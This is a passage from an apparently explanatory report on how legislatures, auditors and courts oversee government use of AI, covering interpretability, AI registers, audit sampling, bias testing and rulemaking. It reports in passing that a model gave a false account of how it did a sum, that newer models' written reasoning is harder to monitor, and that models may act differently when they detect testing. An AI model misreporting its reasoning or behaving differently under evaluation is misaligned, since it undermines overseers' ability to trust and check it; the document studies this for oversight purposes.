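Interpretability researchers try to check such explanations by examining the calculations inside a model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by a team at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the one. Tracing the steps showed that this explanation was false, but the team's methods gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

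A complete account of how a large model works now looks a long way off. Smith and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's team has made a similar change and now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic monitors its models partly with tools that translate their internal activity into readable text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

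Lindsey also gives a reason to expect less from written reasoning in future. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The percentages that Chen and colleagues measured in 2025 therefore can't be applied to the systems agencies are buying now.

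Anthropic's researchers already use interpretability to investigate why a model misbehaved in a particular incident, which is close to what a committee would want after a disastrous decision. But this work requires access to the model's internals, which only the developer has for most commercial models. The best expert witness on why the model made the decision would then be an employee of the company that sold the model.

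### The double black box

In national security, official secrecy adds to these problems. Deeks calls the result a "double black box". The outer box is classification, which keeps the public, most legislators and many officials from seeing what an agency does. The inner box is the agency's AI systems, whose workings even their designers cannot fully follow.

Secrecy hindered oversight long before opaque AI did. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the National Security Agency collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so. Although the witness at the hearing had known the answer, the public found out only through a leak that June. Clapper apologised and kept his job.

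When national security agencies use AI in secret work, even the members of Congress who receive classified briefings may not know what to ask. Patel (2025) explains in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, that they may not find out why an AI-powered weapon failed, how much it did on its own, or whether officials used AI to write an important intelligence report. Congress may therefore not know which incidents deserve a hearing. Contractors make this worse, because government lawyers struggle to trace what data a private company used to train a system.

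Deeks proposes a law, modelled on the rules for covert action, that would require the president to personally approve the riskiest uses of AI and notify Congress. This would give a committee a named decision-maker, which automated decisions most often lack. Patel doubts that the model fits, because notification suits a single operation with a beginning and an end, while a system that supports battlefield command may run day and night. Congress would have to define which of the system's outputs count as events. She also wonders whether members and their staff have the expertise to use what they would receive.

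To address the inner box, the opacity of the AI itself, Deeks suggests that committees routinely ask officials how a system explained its choices, which would give agencies a reason to buy systems that can explain themselves. Evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests this could reward explanations that are merely convincing. Deeks also suggests that Congress could cut off a system's funding until it reaches a set level of accuracy. This is a stronger proposal because people can count a model's mistakes without understanding how it works, though in a classified programme the agency itself would do the counting.

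The outer box is easier to open, since Congress can do it by statute. Patel points out that Congress has already required the executive to review important opinions of the secret surveillance court for release, and that the public learned a good deal about surveillance programmes as a result. She suggested a similar review for the lists of high-impact national-security AI that a presidential memorandum of October 2024 required. But presidents can replace memorandums at any time. The Trump administration issued a new one on national-security AI on 5 June 2026, which *Government AI Use*, a news page run by the privacy group EPIC, describes as removing guardrails.

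### The House hearing of June 2026

The day before that memorandum, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity heard from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. *The AI Security Landscape*, the House Homeland Security Committee's page for the hearing, lists the other witnesses as a Google executive, the head of an industry forum and the founder of a security company. The hearing was about protecting infrastructure from attack, so agencies' decisions about people came up only in passing.

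In EFF's written testimony, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, Guariglia (2026) argues that lawmakers cannot know when government AI makes mistakes if agencies keep its use secret. He blames excessive classification and overly broad protection for suppliers' commercial information, which can prevent a committee from learning about even an unclassified system. He asks Congress to give its members more access and to write its own statute on classified information, which the executive now largely controls.

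Delia Ramirez, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, then asked Guariglia who would be responsible under current law if an autonomous system guarding a city's water supply wrongly flagged a healthy computer as hacked, shut off access and caused a breakdown. "I don't know who's responsible under current law," he replied, according to the unofficial transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. He added that the public would probably have to rely on the city to disclose what had happened, because the system's supplier would not be forthcoming. When Ramirez asked what recourse a poor community would have, he was not sure.

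Guariglia's answers show how little a committee learns when it puts a question about operations and liability to somebody who neither runs such a system nor sells one. They do not prove that the law does not cover the question. Guariglia is a policy analyst, and a lawyer would probably have begun with the city's duty to its residents and the terms of its contract with the supplier. Ramirez also pointed out that most cyberattacks on critical infrastructure go unreported, because the federal cybersecurity agency had yet to finish its first mandatory reporting rule. An official from that agency could have told her when to expect the rule, but none was on the panel. Officials do come when committees call them. Another member, Seth Magaziner, mentioned that a cabinet secretary had appeared before them the previous day.

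## Audits: finding the systems and testing what they do

At a hearing, a committee learns only what its witnesses know and are willing to say. Auditors can check for themselves by reading files, drawing samples and comparing an agency's account with its records. This is the most thorough form of police-patrol oversight. When people do an agency's work, auditors know roughly where to look, because every office has a budget and a staff list. A model that scores claims may appear only as one line in a software contract, so auditors first have to find it.

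### Registers

Many governments now require agencies to publish a list of their AI systems. The completeness of these registers is hard to judge because nobody knows how many systems should be on them. The best measurement comes from the Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes*. Auditors asked 70 government organisations in 2024 which AI systems they were using or had used. The organisations named 433, and only 5% of these, about 22, were in the public register.

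That percentage makes the register look worse than it was. Of the 433 systems, the organisations had abandoned 141 and were still experimenting with 167. About two-thirds of the 433 mainly served internal purposes, such as turning speech into text. If no system was both abandoned and experimental, 125 were in regular use. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 125, the register still missed more than four-fifths of that group.

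The Algorithm Register has grown quickly since then. It had 675 entries on 1 January 2025, according to a government letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, and the register itself showed 1,424 in spring 2026. These totals don't show what share of AI systems the register now covers, because it also lists municipal systems and fixed-rule programs, such as a decision tree that helps health inspectors decide which new care providers to look at first. A search inside one agency gives a better idea of coverage. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency, which pays subsidies to businesses, had registered four algorithms. According to another letter to the Tweede Kamer, a task force later searched the agency and identified 38, of which the agency published nine.

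Britain's register is smaller. Public bodies fill in a standard template for each algorithmic tool, and the government made this mandatory across central government in 2024. The register held 59 records in May 2025, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site. The government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every relevant tool that ministries had identified by March 2025. That target excluded newer tools and the many public bodies attached to ministries.

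The US inventory lists 3,611 uses, far more than the British register, but it has known gaps. It leaves out the Defense Department, which reported 378 AI uses internally as of February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. Adding them would lengthen the public list by about a tenth. FedScoop reports that some agencies also omit the identification numbers that would let an outsider follow a use from year to year. Friedler, the computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less in 2025 than in 2024 about how it protects veterans from inappropriate uses.

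Sometimes an agency leaves an important system out of its inventory. The Small Business Administration (SBA) posted its first inventory in March 2026, two months late. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog who also reports to Congress, found that it omitted a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact. Managers disagreed, even though the model could flag a borrower's loan as fraudulent.

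The managers had a reason to disagree, because the high-impact label brings extra duties. The Dutch court of audit, the Algemene Rekenkamer, noticed the same incentive under the EU's AI law. According to its full report, the organisations rated only 30 systems as high-risk. The US inventory lists 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. FedScoop found that several agencies removed the label around the April 2026 deadline for meeting the safeguards or switching a system off. Some of these decisions may have been correct, but the register doesn't show which, so auditors should sample entries marked low-risk as well as those marked high-risk.

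A legislator may still learn very little from a complete inventory entry. GAO checked the Department of Homeland Security's inventory in February 2026 and found it contained the required information. But EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) notes that the entries give little detail about how well the department's immigration-enforcement tools perform. Since February 2025, Australian agencies have had to publish statements about their use of AI. A year later, many of these statements were hard to find or not very informative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

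Auditors can find systems that an agency hasn't declared. The SBA's pilot appeared in federal contracting documents as a $300,000 deal with the data company Palantir, so anyone comparing contracts with the inventory could have noticed that the pilot was missing. Ontario's auditors used network records. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12,000 of the province's 55,000 staff visited about 400 AI websites between April and August 2025. Microsoft's Copilot, the only government-approved chatbot, accounted for 6% of their chatbot use. A security tool rated 244 of the sites unsafe, though Microsoft also makes that tool.

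The network records showed which sites staff visited but not what they typed. A caseworker may have pasted a claimant's file into one of those sites and asked for a draft refusal, and no register would list that use. Agencies that don't use AI have the same gap, since nobody keeps a register of the shortcuts that front-line workers invent, such as those Lipsky described.

### What auditors ask for

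Once auditors have found a system, they usually start with documents. They ask what the agency wanted the system to do, who approved it, how it performed in tests and what has changed since. They check whether the data going into it matches the agency's records. They also ask who can change the system, because that affects how much they can rely on the other answers. If an analyst can lower a fraud threshold from 25% to 6.25% without approval, test results may not apply to decisions made even a day later.

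Outcome statistics describe the agency's real decisions, including how many claims it refused each month, how often appeals succeeded and how results differed between groups. They work just as well for checking human decision-makers, as the disability adjudicators' grant rates show. But they can be misleading when a model chooses whom to investigate, because an agency that investigates only the claims its model flags never learns how much fraud the model missed. Auditors can ask the agency to investigate a small random sample of the other claims too.

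In a replay test, the auditor runs a stored case through the same version of the system to see whether it makes the same decision. She can then change one detail, such as the claimant's age, and run it again. She can do this only if the agency has kept the version, the settings, any prompt and the case data as they stood on the day of the decision. A fixed-rule program should reproduce its decision exactly, so a mismatch means the records are wrong or somebody has changed something. A language model's answers can vary, so the auditor has to run each case many times. If a model wrongly refuses a particular claim one time in ten, a single replay has a 90% chance of missing the error.

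Auditors can't reliably test a caseworker by resubmitting an old case, because the caseworker may remember the file and will know that somebody is checking. The closest alternative is to send in invented applicants. In 2014, GAO investigators applied for subsidised health insurance under 12 false identities, by phone and online, and obtained coverage for 11. This was good evidence that the checks were weak, but investigators can't invent thousands of applicants or present the same one to the same official twice.

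Replay tests can also be unreliable, because AI models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### How many cases an auditor needs

Suppose auditors expect an agency to get about 10% of its decisions wrong. They want to estimate the rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. If p is the expected error rate and d the margin, the number of randomly chosen cases they need is

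n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03² ≈ 385

The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. For a large agency, the number of cases needed to estimate the overall error rate barely depends on how many cases the agency decides. That number is also the same whether one system or 500 officers made the decisions, so automation doesn't reduce it.

Automation does help auditors find where errors come from. When one system makes every decision, the sample of 385 cases is enough to assess it. To assess each of 500 officers as precisely, auditors would need 500 × 385 = 192,500 cases. They would need fewer if each officer decided only 1,000 cases a year. About 280 per officer would then be enough, because the sample would make up a large part of each officer's work. No audit institution could afford to assess every officer this way, but auditors can use grant rates to pick out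 the officers worth examining.

Auditors need much larger samples to find rare faults. If a fault affects 1 case in 10,000, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 30,000. The fault is still worth finding, because an agency that decides a million cases a year would treat 100 people wrongly. A reviewer who needs half an hour per file would take 15,000 hours to check 30,000 files, or more than eight years of full-time work, while a computer might replay them overnight.

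| What the auditors want to know | One system | 500 officers |
|---|---|---|
| The overall error rate, to within 3 points | 385 cases | 385 cases |
| Each decision-maker's error rate, to within 3 points | The same 385 cases | 192,500 cases |
| Whether a fault affects 1 case in 10,000 | About 30,000 replays | About 30,000 files, read by hand |

But running 30,000 cases is much easier than judging the results. Somebody has to know the right answer to each case, and if that means reading the file, most of the saving disappears. Auditors can avoid reading the files when the rule is definite enough for them to program it separately and compare their program's decisions with the system's. Alternatively, they can check fewer cases by guessing where the fault might be. If a fault that hits 1 in 10,000 cases affects only claimants with foreign pensions, who make up 1% of the caseload, it hits 1 in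 100 of those claimants, and testing about 300 of their cases gives a 95% chance of finding it.

The auditor must start testing again with each new version of a model, because an update can change the decision on any case. If the supplier updates the model every month, a year's testing for the rare fault takes 12 × 30,000 = 360,000 replays. If the old version still works, the auditor can run the same stored cases through both versions and read only those where the decision changed. A workforce changes more gradually. If a tenth of the officers leave each year, last year's sample still describes most of the people making decisions.

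### Testing for discrimination

Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. When an official turns somebody down, an investigator has to work out the official's motive, which she may hide or not know herself. With an algorithm, the investigator can examine what the designers told it to predict, which past cases they trained it on and which facts about people they let it use. Kleinberg and his co-authors emphasized that investigators can also run the algorithm to see whether changing one detail about an applicant changes the result, since they expected reading the code to reveal little.

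Replay tests suit this task because the auditor doesn't need to know the right decision for any claim. Suppose she takes 10,000 stored claims, changes only the claimants' names from typical majority names to typical minority names, and finds that 200 decisions change. If names made no difference and the changes were random, about 100 claimants would lose and 100 would gain, and in 95% of such tests the number of losers would be between 86 and 114. Chance would very rarely produce a split as uneven as 130 losers and 70 gainers.

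A system that shows no such pattern may still discriminate. A postcode or a work history may be closely linked to ethnicity, and changing the name leaves both in place. The auditor therefore also has to compare real outcomes between groups and ask whether the agency has a good reason for using each fact.

Kleinberg and his co-authors say their argument holds only if agencies keep the data and a record of the design choices, and let investigators examine them. Otherwise an algorithm may be as hard to investigate as an official. Agencies often fail to meet this condition. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the Dutch police had not checked for bias in a system that forecasts where and when crime is likely. It also found that the office responsible for identity data could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photographs correctly.

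Ontario had a similar problem with software that matches a person's face to an identity document, which residents will use to reach government services online. The supplier had tested it on 214 people and wrote in its own report that the group was "too small" and not diverse enough. The Auditor General found that the ministry never challenged this. The software was also proprietary, and it was unclear how it reached its decisions.

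A sample of 214 people can be too small to reveal a serious disparity. Suppose a tenth of them, about 21, belonged to one minority group and the software recognised them all. The true failure rate for that group could still be as high as 13%, because at that rate a test of 21 people would show no failures 5% of the time. At the time of the audit, the ministry had no plan for more representative testing. It later told the auditors that it was testing with a wider range of users and would let people prove their identity in person, but the auditors had not yet verified this.

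### What auditors have found

Auditors have so far learned more about how agencies manage their systems than about how often the systems are wrong. For example, for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms from nine organisations, looking for high risk, a large effect on citizens and a mixture of types. Some were simple fixed-rule programs. The court compared each algorithm with its 2021 list of basic requirements, which covered governance, privacy, data and the model, and general IT controls.

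Two of the court's auditors, van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen, explain the procedure in *Experiences on Auditing Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence in the Dutch Government*. Auditors use documents and interviews to rate each safeguard as effective, partly effective or ineffective. They then rate the remaining risk, which they initially set to high if a safeguard is ineffective but may lower if something else compensates for it. They use these ratings to decide whether the algorithm meets the requirements and whether to report a shortcoming to the minister.

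The Netherlands Court of Audit approved three of the nine systems: the ones that decide whether drivers are medically fit, match traffic fines to number plates and check benefit payments. The fines system belongs to one of the agencies that Bovens and Zouridis studied. Approval means that the agency has basic control of the program, but not that the program applies the law correctly.

The six failures had more to do with ordinary management than with sophisticated technology, and auditors could find the same faults in any large IT project. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the identity-data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing with the contractors on who was responsible for what. The auditors had picked algorithms they thought risky, so the two-thirds failure rate can't be assumed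 to hold for all Dutch government algorithms. It also doesn't show how many people received a wrong decision.

The audit led to some changes. The responsible junior minister promised to deal with the shortcomings, although the auditors found the responses of the police and the migration service worrying. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen write that organisations now give privacy higher priority and have improved their documentation. They are judging their own institution's influence, but they also report continuing problems, including an organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty privacy assessments.

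The auditors also warned that switching a system off can have drawbacks. After the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An audit that only checks an algorithm against a list of requirements could miss such drawbacks, because it doesn't examine the faults of the human process that would replace it.

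The Netherlands Court of Audit's 2024 survey found that organisations did not know whether 35% of the AI systems they were using met expectations, in some cases because they had never set any goals. They had not weighed the benefits against the risks for more than half of their systems. They were more confident about the 141 systems they had abandoned, and said 82 of them had performed as expected or better. The court says one reason for abandoning systems was a lack of capacity to develop them further. The organisations were judging their own projects, and nobody can check those judgements if no goals were set in advance.

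EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), a larger European audit, also relied on a questionnaire. Twelve national audit institutions, led by Israel's, asked their governments more than 92 questions about budgets, staff, data and security. All 12 countries reported a shortage of AI experts. All had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and fewer than half could identify a clear AI budget. Governments often measured whether AI saved time, but paid less attention to risks and the quality of the service. The audit helps compare how well prepared governments are, but doesn't show whether any particular system works. It ran from May 2024 to December 2025, and agencies could have replaced their models several times in that period.

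A Senate committee asked GAO to examine how the Defense Department applies its principles for responsible AI. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four said that none of the requirements for their system matched the principles, and three were unsure whether anybody would continuously monitor their system's output. Ten selected uses out of 378 can't show how common such gaps are, but they show that the principles had not reached some of the people building the systems.

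The department's own office for promoting responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. A month earlier, the department had adopted a strategy that put speed first. GAO recommended that the department address the staffing shortage and clarify roles in the forum where officials discuss responsible AI. It also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI, because GAO can only make recommendations.

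Ontario's audit has the best evidence about what AI systems produce. The province had approved 20 suppliers of "AI scribes", which listen to a doctor and patient and write the medical notes. Before approving them, Supply Ontario, the procurement agency, gave every supplier the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals checked the notes. The Auditor General's staff later reviewed the evaluators' comments and found that notes from 12 of the 20 systems named a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine systems invented information, such as a finding of "no masses" that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed important details about the patient's mental health in at least one test.

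More than half of the systems got a drug wrong, which shows that serious errors were common across the products on offer, though two recordings are far too few to estimate one system's error rate. Doctors who type up their notes at the end of the day also forget things, and the test did not include notes that doctors had written themselves, so it can't show whether the scribes are worse than what they replace.

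The more damaging finding is that Supply Ontario gave the results almost no weight when it scored suppliers. Medical experts had found and recorded the errors, but accuracy counted for 4% of a supplier's score, while having a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. There was no minimum mark for accuracy, so a supplier could score zero on it and still win approval. Doctors were supposed to check the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had.

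Supply Ontario also let suppliers process the recordings on their own and submit the notes with a signed statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General noted that a supplier could have run a recording several times. If a system makes a serious mistake in half of its notes, a supplier that runs a recording five times has a 97% chance of getting at least one note without a serious mistake. The Auditor General recommended live demonstrations, and the same reasoning applies to any audit that accepts a supplier's own test results.

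### When agencies withhold records

All of these methods depend on access. GAO spent 18 months trying to find out which computer systems DOGE's teams had been able to use at six agencies, and whether the teams had followed the security rules. GAO reports in *DOGE* (2026) that four of the agencies disclosed access to more than 23 systems, some of which held personal information, but did not give enough detail to show whether team members could alter the data or only read it. The SBA and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer the questions about access.

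The evidence on safeguards was just as incomplete. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau showed that six team members had received a privacy briefing and four had completed security training, but provided no evidence for the others. The Department of Education supplied signed rules of behaviour for five of its six team members and did not reply to GAO's repeated requests for the sixth.

*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that three agencies cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. The general counsel of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) said GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's ranking member (its most senior member from the minority party). *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that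 two agencies challenged GAO's authority to investigate. GAO replied that the law gives it a right to the information and that agencies had routinely supplied such records in the past. NOAA's objection is weak because GAO can start an audit on its own initiative.

GAO was asking who had an account and what the account allowed, which computer systems normally record, so none of this involved opaque AI. Where agencies had cooperated, GAO got definite answers. In April 2026 it reported that DOGE's team at the Treasury had had broad access to three payment systems and that one member had failed to secure information properly. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that the team had entered the personnel systems during the period it examined. But by September, the Treasury bureau concerned had carried out none of GAO's six recommendations.

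Newhouse (2026) reports in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE* that agencies also withheld information from another GAO audit, which tried to establish how many people worked for DOGE and whether they had followed conflict-of-interest rules. GAO can sue for records, but a judge dismissed its best-known suit, filed in 2002 against Vice President Dick Cheney over the records of his energy task force. A congressional committee could issue a subpoena instead, but the members who had asked for the audit of system access were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the committees.

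Inspectors general work inside the agencies and may get answers that GAO can't. SBA managers discussed the missing fraud pilot with their inspector general's staff, while the agency ignored GAO's questions about DOGE. But inspectors general are easier to remove. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the SBA's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate the eight who had sued, because the president could give notice and dismiss them again.

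The SBA office's 2026 report on the missing pilot shows that the dismissals did not end critical audits. It is harder to detect how the dismissals affect which subjects auditors choose. An inspector general who could be fired overnight has a reason to avoid the systems the White House cares about most, and nobody outside the office will know which audits it decided not to start.

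## Procedures fixed in advance: records, reasons, public comment and impact assessments

Auditors usually examine a system after it has begun deciding cases. A legislature can act earlier by requiring an agency to announce its plans, keep records and give reasons before it changes anything. These requirements can work even without an audit, because people harmed by a decision can ask a court to rule on whether the agency met them.

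### Why legislatures want a warning

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast, in *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), explain why Congress can't rely on correcting an agency after it drifts. A correction needs a new law, and some of the people who must agree to that law may like the agency's new policy.

In a simplified version of their argument, the House of Representatives wants an industry to cut its emissions by 30%, the Senate by 50% and the president by 60%, and they compromise on 45%. The agency then writes rules that require 58%. The House would like to go back to 45%, but the president prefers 58% and can veto a bill that changes it. If the agency requires 70%, all three want less, but the president has no reason to accept anything below 50%, which is as far from his 60% as 70% is. In either case, the 45% compromise cannot be restored, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

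Procedures help oversight by slowing the agency down and exposing its plans. Under the most formal kind of US rulemaking, an agency must announce the proposed change, invite comments, hold a trial-like hearing and support its final rule with substantial evidence. Members of Congress hear from constituents while the old policy is still in force. They can then block the agency from working on the plan by adding a condition to a spending bill.

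Procedures also influence whose information counts. A company must prove that a drug is safe before selling it, but when McCubbins and colleagues were writing, the government had to prove that a chemical was dangerous before banning it. Chemical companies therefore had more influence over the result than drug companies did. McCubbins and colleagues call this "stacking the deck" in favour of the groups that the legislature wants to help. Congress can do this without knowing what the right policy will be in ten years, as long as it knows who should have a say in it.

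Balla (1998), in *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, found evidence against deck-stacking in a reform of how Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected their fees to fall than to those the reform was supposed to benefit, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Balla adds that Congress may still have influenced the agency in other ways, and a single reform can't settle the matter. But people who are about to lose money have the best reason to write a detailed comment, so the same thing probably happens elsewhere. His result is weaker evidence against the argument about early warning, because doctors who protest to the agency can also alert Congress.

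An agency that wants 1,000 officers to become stricter has to send them instructions, and one of them may object or pass the instructions to someone outside the agency. This slows the change and can alert Congress to it, so Congress never had to require such a delay by law. With software, an analyst can lower a fraud threshold from 25% to 6.25% and change who comes under investigation by the next morning, and Congress may hear about it only when claimants complain.

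### Public comment

When a US agency proposes a rule, it usually has to publish the proposal, accept written comments and respond to significant objections. Caputo notes that the revised standard for fine-particle pollution drew 700,000 comments. At two minutes each, reading them would take one person about 23,000 hours, or 13 years of full-time work. Most comments on major rules are copies of form letters, and agencies give priority to parties likely to sue.

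Agencies have used software to sort comments for years. Coglianese told a panel in July 2026 that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. The legal requirement is easy to apply to AI sorting because it covers how the agency answers comments, not how it reads them. If the final rule ignores a serious objection, the person who raised it can point to the omission, whether a contractor or a model missed it.

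AI does make it easier to leave out public comments on purpose. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants fell under the diversity programmes that officials wanted to eliminate. The prompt came to light through a lawsuit. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told the panel that officials could just as easily have a model ignore every comment that mentions race. Managers could give human readers the same order, but then many people would know about it.

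Caputo would give the public an AI guide to each proposed rule. It would explain what the rule changes, citing the agency's documents, and help people turn their concerns into comments the agency has to answer. Another tool would group the comments by issue, so anyone could see which objections had received a reply. This might help the groups that lost out in Balla's study, because they would need less expert help to write a useful comment. But the agency would control the guide and could make it emphasise benefits and play down costs. Caputo therefore wants independent experts to check samples of the guide's answers. He also wants agencies to verify that comments come from real people, because AI-generated comments are already flooding some rulemakings.

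### Records and reasons

A court judges a rule by its administrative record, which contains the evidence, comments and analysis the agency considered, and by the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency can't defend the rule with better reasons it thought of after being sued. An agency staffed by people meets this requirement with a written explanation that connects the evidence to the decision. Judges rarely ask what officials were thinking, so they have always tolerated a good deal of opacity.

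ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and that its top lawyer was content with rules that were good enough. Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute at the trade union federation AFL-CIO, told the July panel that this could cause legal problems, because judges look for a rational connection between the evidence and the decision and may not find one if nobody knows how the AI system reached its result.

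McFerran's warning applies best when the model's output is part of the evidence, such as a cost estimate that nobody can reproduce. If a model only drafted the explanation, a judge can compare that explanation with the record as though a junior lawyer had written it. Invented sources would be a serious problem in either case, but an opponent can easily find them. A left-leaning coalition sponsored the panel, and none of the speakers Government Executive quotes cited a case in which a court struck down a rule because of AI.

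The record can include a model's work only if somebody has kept it. If a model summarised the comments, a court or auditor might need the prompt, the model version and the summary. The National Archives issued guidance in August 2026 on when agencies should preserve such material. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that there is no "one size fits all" approach. That flexibility is reasonable when a chatbot tidies up an email, but an agency that discards the prompts behind a rule may be unable to show how it handled the evidence.

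Agencies also give reasons for individual decisions, often in a form letter that cites a regulation but doesn't help the claimant understand the decision. Caputo points out that a language model could cheaply write a letter that identifies the missing medical evidence and what would help on appeal. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are unreliable, so the agency would have to check each reason against the file and the legal criteria. A fixed-rule program has an advantage because it can print the rule it applied.

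### When new software amounts to a new rule

In an Arkansas case about home care, a court treated a change of software as a change of rule. The software was a fixed-rule program, not AI. Nurses had used their judgement to decide how many hours of help each disabled person on a low income should get. In January 2016 the state replaced their judgement with a formula that placed people in tiers, each with a fixed number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services says federal officials approved its new programme on the understanding that it would use an objective tool.

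Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the formula had cut their hours by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The harms they described included going without food and remaining in soiled clothing, according to Midpage, a legal research service. But they sued on procedural grounds, arguing that the department's public notice had not specifically mentioned the formula.

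In November 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the seven. In May 2018 the trial judge, Wendell Griffen, ruled that the notice had failed to describe the nature and significance of the new method. He barred the department from using the method to set anyone's hours until it had properly adopted a rule. According to *ARChoices*, a document by the recipients' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, senior officials had testified that they did not understand the formula. A better notice might have exposed this problem before the cuts began, because the department would have had to find someone who could describe the formula.

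The department was soon using the formula again. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018) reports that the department proposed an emergency rule, which the Legislative Council, a committee of state legislators, approved within days of the judgment. Griffen held the department in contempt for "willful defiance", but the state's Supreme Court overturned his finding five to two in 2019, the newspaper reported. The procedure brought the formula before legislators, as McCubbins and colleagues would expect, but more than two years late, and the legislators let the department keep it.

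*Ledgerwood* is a good guide when software changes what people receive, but it is less helpful for a fraud threshold, which an agency can describe as an internal instruction about where to look. Federal agencies generally don't need public comment for internal procedures. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that they don't need it to reinterpret an existing rule either. Retraining a model is harder to classify because the agency may change thousands of outcomes without writing a new rule. Human agencies have a similar gap, since nobody would have had to announce it if the Arkansas nurses had gradually become stricter.

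### Impact assessments

Vought's 2025 memorandum fills part of this gap for high-impact AI in US federal agencies. Agencies must test a system and assess its likely effects before using it, then monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also take feedback from the public and, where appropriate, offer people a human review and an appeal.

The impact assessment would help an overseer in two ways. The agency must compare the AI with its existing process, which means looking at how well its staff do the job now. An official must also sign to accept the risk, so a congressional committee would know whom to call as a witness.

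Outsiders can't do much to enforce these requirements. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't sue just because the agency skipped a test. The "independent" reviewer of an assessment works for the same agency. Small pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer, whose job includes promoting AI, can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The memorandum doesn't cover programs that only apply rules written by people, so a federal version of the Arkansas formula would be exempt.

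Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrew four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that monitoring rules were unfinished and nobody had completed the independent review. Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation, Commerce, and Health and Human Services had not posted updated inventories.

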